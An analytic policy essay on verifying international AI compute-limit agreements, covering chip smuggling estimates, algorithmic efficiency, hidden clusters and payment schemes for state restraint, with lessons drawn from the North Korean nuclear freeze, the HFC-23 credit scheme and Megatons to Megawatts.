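Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. Half of the chips in the alleged cases came from a single case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Second, it estimated how many sellers there were in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

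The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's central assumption is that the known cases make up about a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling. Most of the allegations have also not yet come to trial.

Other evidence supports this. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. This implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. A September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

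The Chinese government may still be able to find these chips, even though they are missing from American records. If China joined an agreement, it could order their owners to declare them. But if it wanted to cheat, it would have a stock of chips whose movements foreign inspectors could not easily reconstruct.

The worldwide figures also have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace all but about a million of the rest. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though a real one would almost certainly be much smaller because the missing chips probably have many owners.

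Even the total is uncertain by a similar amount. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its count by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Treaty inspectors could demand better records from manufacturers than outside researchers can get, but they would start with a discrepancy large enough to fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

### Better algorithms as a second route

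Enrichment gave North Korea a way to make bomb material without a reactor. The closest equivalent in AI is finding training methods that produce the same capability with less compute. A state can do this openly, with the chips its quota allows.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, compared with the threefold that Scher and colleagues assume. At sixfold a year, efficiency grows 36-fold in two years, so a state that kept to a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations could then train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations when the agreement began. At threefold a year, the figure would be 9 × 10²⁴.

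Negotiators could lower the ceiling to compensate, but that would make violations harder to detect. To hold ability constant for two years at the faster rate, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 2.8 × 10²², which 1,000 chips could reach in 19 hours. A hidden project that once needed 10,000 chips and 15 megawatts for 290 days would need about 280 chips and 0.4 megawatts over the same period, far below what satellites can pick out.

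In December 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discussed how AI companies could set shared limits on their models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. He credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute had become an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

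According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some powerful models and said that Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. He expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, though he still regarded compute as an important foundation for AI development.

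These disclosures weaken the case for a high ceiling. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026 with at least a tenfold margin. By the calculation above, a site able to train one of them in under a year would need at most about 15 megawatts, just above the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

Readers on the forum LessWrong noticed the problem within a day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news bad for most agreements that rely on checking compute. It pointed out that the AI Futures Project's plan lets companies publish new algorithms because the plan expects inspectors to watch every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" of the released models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train,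 and that newer methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. If he is right, a hidden project would still need around 10,000 chips for most of a year, until methods improve again.

The 36-fold figure may also overstate what a small hidden project could gain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. Researchers who measure progress on the largest models may therefore find gains that a state using 10²⁴ operations could not fully reproduce.

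Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That seems optimistic, because a new method can spread as a few pages of text, and inspectors have nothing to count or seal. One discovery can also save years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

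### Training spread over many sites

A state could also split one training run across several smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the main difficulties for verification. If sites with around 5,000 chips can work together, inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

Decentralised training has so far worked only on a small scale. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful run at about 0.1 per cent the size of a frontier model. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, that is about 10²³. Such a run would be below Scher and colleagues' ceiling but well above the level at which they would require approval.

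Ordinary computers are not yet a realistic substitute for AI chips either. The same article cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organise in secret.

Spreading the work across several sites makes each one less conspicuous, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed. If anything, it increases that number, because chips in different places spend more time waiting for data from one another. This is another reason to track chips as well as buildings. Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a quota because they reduce the number of chips needed.

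### How chips differ from centrifuges

The greatest advantage chip inspectors would have over the IAEA is the supply chain. North Korea went from a couple of dozen Pakistani centrifuges to a hall with 2,000, but nobody can make more H100s just by studying a few. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the high-speed memory these processors need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They conclude that no state could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

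A state that wanted to hide compute would have to divert chips from a small number of known factories or keep back some it already owned. If inspectors controlled the factories, the hidden stock could not grow. They would need access to Chinese factories too, since China also makes AI chips.

This advantage is only potential. The United States has had influence over nearly all of these companies since its controls began in 2022, yet hundreds of thousands of chips have probably still been smuggled into China. But nobody was tracking each chip to its final location, and the Chinese government had no duty to help. An agreement that required both tracking and the government's help would make smuggling much harder.

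Chips also go out of date, whereas plutonium stays usable for decades, so old chips would become less and less useful to a state trying to keep up with rivals. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, a hidden stock would fall from 3 per cent of the total to about 0.5 per cent in two years.

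This helps less when the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability. A hidden cluster can still do as many operations as before, and better algorithms get more out of each one. With algorithmic efficiency growing sixfold a year, the cluster could train far more capable models after two years even though its share of the world's compute had fallen. A successful agreement might also slow the development of new chips, which would keep the hidden ones competitive for longer.

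Chips are easier to control than centrifuges while they are still at the factory, but harder to control once they have left it. The existing stock of chips is therefore the main weakness of a quota, and that stock grows each year that governments put off an agreement.

### Whether payment makes hiding more attractive

Any quota that keeps a state below the compute it wants gives it a reason to hide some, whether or not the state is paid. China received no payment under the American export controls, and smugglers still brought in chips. But this shows only what happens under a limit that China never accepted. The smugglers were breaking American law for profit, and a government that had agreed to a limit might have stopped them.

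Payment gives a state more to lose if it is caught hiding compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hidden compute is worth 50 to a state, and that if discovered it would lose 20 through sanctions and damage to its reputation. With an even chance of being caught, it expects to lose only 10, so it hides the compute. A payment of 80 that stops on discovery raises the expected loss to 50, enough to cancel the gain. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the payment would have to be 480.

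So a state that is paid only if it complies with a quota has less reason to hide compute than a state under the same quota without payment. The effect is strong when inspectors are likely to find the hidden compute and very weak when they are not. A payment that did not depend on compliance would not deter hiding.

Payment can also work in the opposite direction, by helping to fund the hidden project. KEDO's oil cost $100 million in 2002, enough to buy about 3,200 H100s at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. This matters mainly for poor states, since a country that can already afford large data centres would not need the money.

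The payer may also hesitate to stop paying. When KEDO cut off the oil over enrichment, North Korea restarted the plants it had kept idle in exchange for that oil. A government that discovered a few thousand hidden chips would face a similar choice, because ending the payments could free the other state to build openly. If that state expects the payer to overlook a small violation, the threat to stop paying will deter it much less.

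A state that doubts the payments will continue also has reason to keep some compute in reserve, even if it would honour a deal it trusted. North Korea probably expanded its enrichment effort once the promised reactors had fallen badly behind schedule. Under an unpaid quota, a state would have no payments to worry about, although it could still fear that others would cheat.

Payment would also bring in states that would otherwise have refused to sign. Some of them would probably cheat, which could increase hidden compute worldwide. But without a deal, those states could have built as much as they liked in the open. The payer still gains if a state holds less compute in total, including what it hides, than it would have held without an agreement.

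Payment by itself is therefore unlikely to make a state hide more, provided that the money arrives on time and stops when inspectors find a serious violation. It would most discourage hidden sites of 10,000 chips or more, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding. It would do little to discourage hidden sites of 1,000 chips, and nothing to discourage better algorithms, which a state could use without breaking the quota.

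## Would payments reward a compute build-up, and could their terms prevent it?

A state that expects payment for limiting its compute may build openly before it signs, because a larger stock of chips would justify a larger payment. North Korea started its reactors years before anyone offered to pay it to stop, whereas a government planning data centres now could know about the payment before it orders any chips.

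### Leverage that earns an income

In the earlier illustration, a state spent 40 on a plant that was not worth building and then took a payment to stop. If the payer paid only the minimum of 30, the state lost 10, so a state that expected this would not have started building.

The loss arose because the half-built plant earned nothing, like North Korea's two large reactors, which never ran. A data centre can open in stages and rent out its first chips while builders finish the rest. If the state earns back 30 of the 40 before it makes a deal, even the minimum payment leaves it with a gain of 20.

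| Earned back before the deal | Result at the minimum payment (30) | Result with an even split (105) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –10 | 65 |
| 10 | 0 | 75 |
| 20 | 10 | 85 |
| 30 | 20 | 95 |

The state has to earn back only 10, a quarter of what it spent, to break even against the toughest possible payer.

However, the income also makes the threat more genuine. A state that earned 30 along the way and then finished the plant would end up 20 ahead without a deal, the same as it would with the minimum payment. The payer is then buying restraint from a state that really would have built, and overpays only by the amount above the minimum, which is 75 of the 105 in an even split. But the payer can't easily work out the minimum, because the state knows far more about what its data centres earn.

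Resale value reduces the payment needed to make a state stop. If the state could sell its chips for 30 after stopping, it would do as well as if it had finished the plant, and would need no payment. The 1994 freeze left the plants idle, but a state under a compute quota could keep using its permitted chips and collect rental income as well as the payment.

### States that could build and states that could only announce

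The state in the earlier example has 100,000 H100s and says it will own 400,000 in three years. The extra 300,000 would cost about $9.4 billion at the 2025 price, and all 400,000 would draw about 600 megawatts. A state with the money, the electricity and a willing supplier could make that threat believable. It would probably also have commercial uses for the chips, so a small payment would not persuade it to stop.

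Many states lack at least one of these things but could still publish a plan. Because an announcement costs almost nothing, a payer should count only chips that have arrived.

Nearly every state has to import advanced chips, so the payer can also withhold them, an option the Americans lacked in 1994. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would control exports of AI chips and of the equipment and materials for making them. A coalition that can refuse to sell chips does not have to pay a state to go without them. Refusal works less well if smuggling continues or if China sells its own chips to states outside the agreement.

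Being paid would probably matter little to the United States and China, which are also the most likely payers. Their companies build data centres to make money, and both governments want the economic and military advantages. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025 would cost about $600 billion at the 2025 price, so a payment on the scale of KEDO's oil would be trivial by comparison. Each government would mainly want the other to stop too.

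Manufactured leverage is therefore mainly a risk with states between these extremes, which can afford many chips but do not lead the field.

### The HFC-23 credits

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, was a large scheme that paid for restraint measured against a baseline. Projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own emissions targets.

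Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant with a waste rate of 3 per cent produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of refrigerant. Destroying that gas cost about €90 and earned the plant 351 credits. At €10 each, the credits were worth €3,510, more than twice the roughly €1,600 that the tonne of refrigerant sold for.

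The regulators saw the danger and limited the credits a plant could earn. They capped the output that counted towards credits at the plant's highest yearly output between 2000 and 2004, and the waste rate at its lowest yearly rate in that period or 3 per cent, whichever was lower. Plants that had operated for less than three years in that period could not take part.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* that regulators announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003 but counted output through 2004. Managers therefore had a year or more to raise their baselines by increasing production.

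Some plants probably raised their output to get larger payments. Participating plants increased output by about 50 per cent between 2002 and 2004; analysts had expected 33 per cent. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* (November 2010), 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output of the period in 2004. The panel considered this inconclusive because demand for the refrigerant was rising and some plants had switched from making other chemicals.

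The plants' behaviour after they joined is better evidence, because it changed when the credits ran out. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch compared the plants' monitoring reports in a request to change the rules, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010). Waste rates had varied widely before the scheme, but at most plants they then settled at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. Two plants used up their yearly allowance early, and both produced much less waste gas while they could earn nothing from it. One averaged a waste rate of 1.1 per cent over five months, below its lowest yearly rate before the scheme, 1.64 per cent.

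Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then slowed down or stopped until 1 May, when its next crediting year began. The CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached their limits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) concluded that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant the plants made.

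The panel confirmed the cases that Carbon Market Watch had described but did not find the same behaviour at every plant. Six plants produced more than their limit and two produced less. The panel also suggested that some plants might simply have scheduled their yearly maintenance for after they reached the limit.

A separate Kyoto scheme at times let Russian plants earn credits for producing extra waste gas. At one plant, the waste rate for sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from a historical 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. The CDM's limits, though imperfect, probably prevented similar increases.

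It is less clear whether the CDM projects increased emissions overall. Munnings and colleagues modelled 12 of the plants from 2006 to 2013. In their middle scenario, the plants earned credits for about 5,900 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not otherwise have released. They also destroyed about the same amount without earning credits, because their baselines stayed fixed while their emissions would have grown. With the gaming included, the other scenarios ranged from a net increase equal to 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to a net decrease of 503 million. The result depends largely on how fast emissions would have grown without the scheme, which nobody could observe. A payer would face the same uncertainty about a state's plans for compute.

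The buyers clearly paid too much. By July 2015, the 19 projects had earned 540 million credits, which would be worth €5.4 billion at €10 each. Munnings and colleagues put the initial cost of the equipment at about $13.6 million per plant, or about $260 million for all 19, and running costs were small.

A state would find it harder to inflate its compute than a chemical plant does to inflate its waste, because the state has to buy chips and find electricity for them, while the plant's operators can change its waste rate by adjusting how they run it. Even so, the case supports the prediction that some recipients will build up their compute if they learn about the payment before their baselines are set.

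### What happened when the credits ended

In 2010, the CDM's board put the HFC-23 rules on hold. China and India opposed tightening them, according to Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed to Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty* (2010), and a UN spokesman said the rules already excluded new plants and tied credits to past production. In November 2011, the board announced stricter rules, which lowered the waste rate that could earn credits to 1 per cent (*CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, calculated in *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) that this cut the credits by two-thirds, but complained that plants still had a reason to overproduce and that the change did not affect crediting periods already under way.

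The European Union went further and banned the credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) argued that the returns encouraged plants to make as much refrigerant as the rules allowed, and that the countries with most of the projects could afford to destroy the gas themselves.

Without buyers for the credits, destruction of HFC-23 under the scheme fell to zero by the end of 2014, according to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020). India let its producers release the gas until October 2016. Global emissions, estimated from air samples, rose from 9,600 tonnes in 2009 to 14,500 in 2014. Stanley and colleagues think that plants switched off some, but not all, of their destruction equipment, and that newer plants, which had never qualified for credits, added to the increase.

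China then reported that it had destroyed 98 per cent of its HFC-23 in 2017, but the air samples showed global emissions reaching a record in 2018. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, found that global emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,000 in 2023, still about five times what countries had reported for 2021. Emissions from eastern China accounted for about a third of the gap, and the rest came from places that the monitoring stations cannot pinpoint.

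Scientists could discover this because HFC-23 stays in the air for centuries, where nobody can hide it. Computation leaves no such trace, so a false report about compute could go unnoticed for longer.

### Choosing a baseline and deciding who qualifies

The simplest protection against states building compute to gain leverage is to set the baseline at a date before talks begin. When a government first mentions payment, it could name a date that has already passed, so that compute built after that date would not count.

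However, an old baseline excludes genuine plans as well as invented ones. In 1994, North Korea would almost certainly have refused a baseline limited to its one working reactor, because it would have received very little oil in return. Compute also grows much faster than reactor capacity. If a state's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a baseline two years old would cover only 16 per cent of the chips it owned when it signed, and states that started late would lose the most.

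The records for a past date would also be incomplete, so a state could exaggerate what it held. Setting a date can't fully pre-empt a build-up either, because researchers have published treaty drafts since 2023 and governments could have acted on them.

A payer could instead ignore past building and offer every state the same terms for accepting the same ceiling. A state would then gain nothing by building first, and one that had never built would not lose out. The IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons already do something similar. Wasil and colleagues note that both encourage states to join by helping members with peaceful uses of the technology.

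The HFC-23 scheme barred new plants from earning credits. This stopped companies from building plants to earn credits, but it also gave new plants no reason to destroy their gas. *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, proposed covering every plant in every country and basing payments on the actual cost of controlling emissions.

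Offering every state the same payment would be expensive, because most of the money would go to states that were never going to build up compute. At $100 million per state per year, paying three states would cost $300 million a year, and paying 150 would cost $15 billion. A smaller flat payment might not persuade the few states that would give up the most. NRDC's principle of paying actual costs would reduce the total, but a state's main cost would be lost income from AI, which is much harder to check than the price of an incinerator.

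Either approach could also discourage governments from acting on their own. A government already considering limits on data centres, perhaps to save electricity, might wait until someone paid it to impose them. China taxed the revenue from its HFC-23 credits at 65 per cent, so it had a financial interest in keeping the payments going.

Payment terms should not improve for states that hold out, or those states will refuse early offers, as Bas and Coe found with nuclear programmes.

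### Paying reliably

KEDO's oil arrived late in most years, and North Korea could not be sure that Congress would fund the next delivery. Two changes would help, though they conflict with each other.

One option is to pay in instalments, each covering a short period such as three months, after inspectors confirm that the state stayed within its quota. If the state broke the agreement, the payer would lose one instalment at most. The state would also know exactly what it had to do to receive the next one.

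But a payer could then save money by delaying the inspections or disputing their results. The recipient might also try to influence the measurements. The CDM's panel found that nothing in the HFC-23 rules stopped a plant from measuring its waste gas several times and choosing the most favourable result. Inspectors should therefore take the measurements themselves. Even then, they could certify only what they could see, so a site with 1,000 hidden chips might not affect the payments.

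The other change is to commit the money in advance. The payers could deposit several years of payments with a neutral bank, which would release each instalment when the inspectors reported compliance. Eight years of oil at the 2002 price would have cost about $800 million. If that money had been deposited at the start, Congress could not have held up the deliveries or added conditions about missiles in 1998.

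The fund would be politically difficult as well as expensive. Legislators would have to approve the whole amount at once, before seeing whether the other side would comply, and many would refuse. A new government would also inherit a deal it could not easily change. If the payers could veto each release of money, they would have the freedom to respond that American officials wanted in 1994, but the recipient would have much less reason to trust the fund.

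A compromise would be to keep two years of payments in the bank and top them up annually. If a legislature stopped paying, the recipient would then have two years' warning, which it could use to negotiate or prepare to build.

### Keeping one dispute from ending the deal

In 2002, KEDO stopped all oil shipments because of North Korea's uranium enrichment, although North Korea still kept its plutonium plants frozen. A compute agreement could set out a separate procedure for suspected breaches. Inspectors would investigate within a fixed time while most payments continued, and the bank would hold back the rest until the investigation ended.

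START I, a treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons, offers a partial model. Its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission brought together diplomats, officers and technical experts several times a year, and either side could call a special session. The meetings were confidential, which made it easier to settle a problem without a public accusation. Wasil and colleagues report that the two sides resolved their treaty disputes through the commission and ordinary diplomacy.

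The commission could decide only by consensus, so it worked only while both governments wanted it to. Its successor under the later New START treaty met in October 2021 and had not met again by January 2023, when the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following month. A compute agreement could let a majority or an independent panel decide instead, but major powers might not accept this.

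A slow inspection procedure would also give a cheating state time to finish a training run. At Kumchang-ri, about nine months passed between the American demand for access and the first visit. In that time, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform nearly 10²⁶ operations. The terms would therefore have to require inspection within days or weeks of a demand.

A procedure also cannot save a deal that one side wants to leave for other reasons. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, partly because the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran continued to comply at first but began to exceed the deal's limits as American sanctions intensified.

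### Buying chips instead of paying for a freeze

Removing chips from a country would make a compute agreement harder to reverse than the 1994 freeze, which left the plants and the spent fuel in North Korea.

The United States made a deal of this kind with Russia in February 1993, a month before the North Korean crisis began. According to Pavlov and Rybachekov, Russia agreed to take 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons, enough for 20,000 warheads, and dilute it over 20 years into fuel for American power stations. Two companies, Tenex in Russia and USEC in the United States, handled the trade.

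The deal was completed in December 2013, when the last shipment arrived, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). The fuel met about a third of American enrichment needs while the deal ran, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). Fox News' *US, Russia complete 'Megatons to Megawatts' program aimed at eliminating uranium* (2015) put the total price at $17 billion, which works out to about $850,000 per warhead's worth of uranium.

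| | Fuel oil for North Korea | Uranium from Russia |
|---|---|---|
| What the payer bought | Continued restraint | A fixed stock of material |
| What it received | Nothing it could use or sell | Fuel for power stations |
| Effect of stopping halfway | The other side can restart everything | The material already delivered stays out of weapons |
| End point | The first new reactor, years late | 500 tonnes |

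The purchase avoided several of the problems of 1994. Each shipment was a completed exchange, so neither side had to trust the other for long. American buyers could recover much of the money by selling the fuel to power companies. Russia could not have earned more by producing more uranium, because the agreement fixed the amount and required it to come from weapons. Anton Khlopkov, who directs a Russian research centre on energy and security, called the deal "the only time in history when disarmament was actually profitable", as quoted in Discover's *Russia's Decommissioned Nuclear Bombs Provide 10% of U.S. Electricity*.

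It was also an easier deal to make, because Russia no longer needed the uranium it was selling. The purchase reduced a dangerous surplus, but Russia kept a large arsenal and the ability to enrich more.

For compute, a payer could buy chips on a fixed list, each identified by serial number and made before a set date. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. The payer could earn some of that back by running them in monitored data centres. The purchase would cover chips already in circulation before an agreement, which are the hardest for inspectors to track.

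Unlike uranium, however, chips lose value quickly, so a state might gladly sell its old chips and spend the money on better ones. The purchase would need to come with a limit on new chip imports, and the state might want regular payments for accepting that limit. If the chips were bought, less would depend on the state's continued restraint, but some restraint would still be needed.

A state that gave up its chips would also have little left to threaten with, so it would probably ask for most of the money upfront. It might prefer to move the chips to a monitored site in a neutral country, where it would still own them and receive the income. That would cost the payer less, but the state would have to trust the host country not to seize them.

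### What AI proposals offer, and how states could leave

Published proposals cover limits in much more detail than payment. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to today's AI systems, so a state that joined would give up only future advances. They would also offer states security and access to infrastructure, but otherwise they rely on pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project. They expect US and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states. This may be right, but the agreement would then depend on both governments staying committed.

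Wasil and colleagues suggest that members could share safe applications of AI. Sharing these costs less than paying cash. If a state broke the rules, a supplier could withdraw access to a service it runs, but it could not take back a model the state had already copied. The offer would be worth little to a state that already had good models of its own.

Under either idea, a negotiator would still have to decide how much access each state would receive, how long it would last, and what would happen to it during a dispute.

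The length of the agreement matters for the same reasons. Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. At $100 million a year, paying one state for 30 years would cost $3 billion, and no legislature is likely to deposit that in advance for an agreement with no end date. Other researchers have recommended a fixed term instead. Under their proposal, a new organisation would be set up at the start, and when the term ended it would specify how AI development could safely resume. States could withdraw earlier only in extraordinary circumstances.

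A fixed-term agreement is easier to fund, but as it nears its end, the recipient could announce plans to build more compute and ask for a higher price to renew. The payers could reduce this risk by agreeing on the renewal terms at the start.

Early withdrawal is more dangerous because a state that left a compute agreement with 100,000 H100s on its territory could perform 10²⁶ operations within a month. In 1993, North Korea used the NPT's three-month notice period as a bargaining deadline. A notice period in a compute agreement would give other governments time to respond, but only if inspectors kept the chips under control until it ended. Storing the chips abroad would be safer.

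### The cost of refusing to pay

A government could avoid all these problems by announcing that it will never pay. If states believed this, none would build compute to get paid. But some would still build it because they wanted the capacity, and the government would have given up one way of stopping them. An agreement without those states might not be worth having.

In the illustration, a finished plant would cause the payer 180 in harm. If the payer gives 105 to a state that would really have built one, it comes out 75 ahead. But if the offer also tempts a second state, which would not otherwise have built, and the payer has to give it 105 as well, the payer has spent 210 to avoid 180 in harm. It would have done better to refuse both.

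At a price of 60, the first deal would leave the payer 120 ahead, so it could pay two opportunistic states without losing money. The lower price would also tempt fewer of them, because a state that spent 40 on a build-up would gain 20 instead of the 65 it would gain at a price of 105. Refusing to pay any state makes sense only if the payer can't keep the price down or tell which states could really build.

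Export controls and sanctions can replace payment for states that depend on imported chips. They are less useful against a state that can get chips elsewhere, and that state's absence would also damage an agreement most. Paying a few such states, with payments measured from a baseline set before the talks, would be a reasonable risk. Offering to pay any state according to how much it has built would repeat the mistake of the HFC-23 scheme by rewarding a build-up, and the chips could keep earning money after the payments stopped.
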